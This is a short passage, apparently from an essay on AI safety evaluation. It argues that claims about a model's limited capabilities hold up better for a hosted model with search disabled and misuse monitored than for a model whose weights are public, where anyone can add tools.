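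What a developer can assume about a model's tools depends on how it releases the model. A company that hosts its own model can switch off search, monitor for misuse and, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. It can then defend a claim that depends on the model having no search tool, although users can still paste in their own text. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can connect the model to the internet, so a claim that the model can't do something must hold whatever tools people might add.
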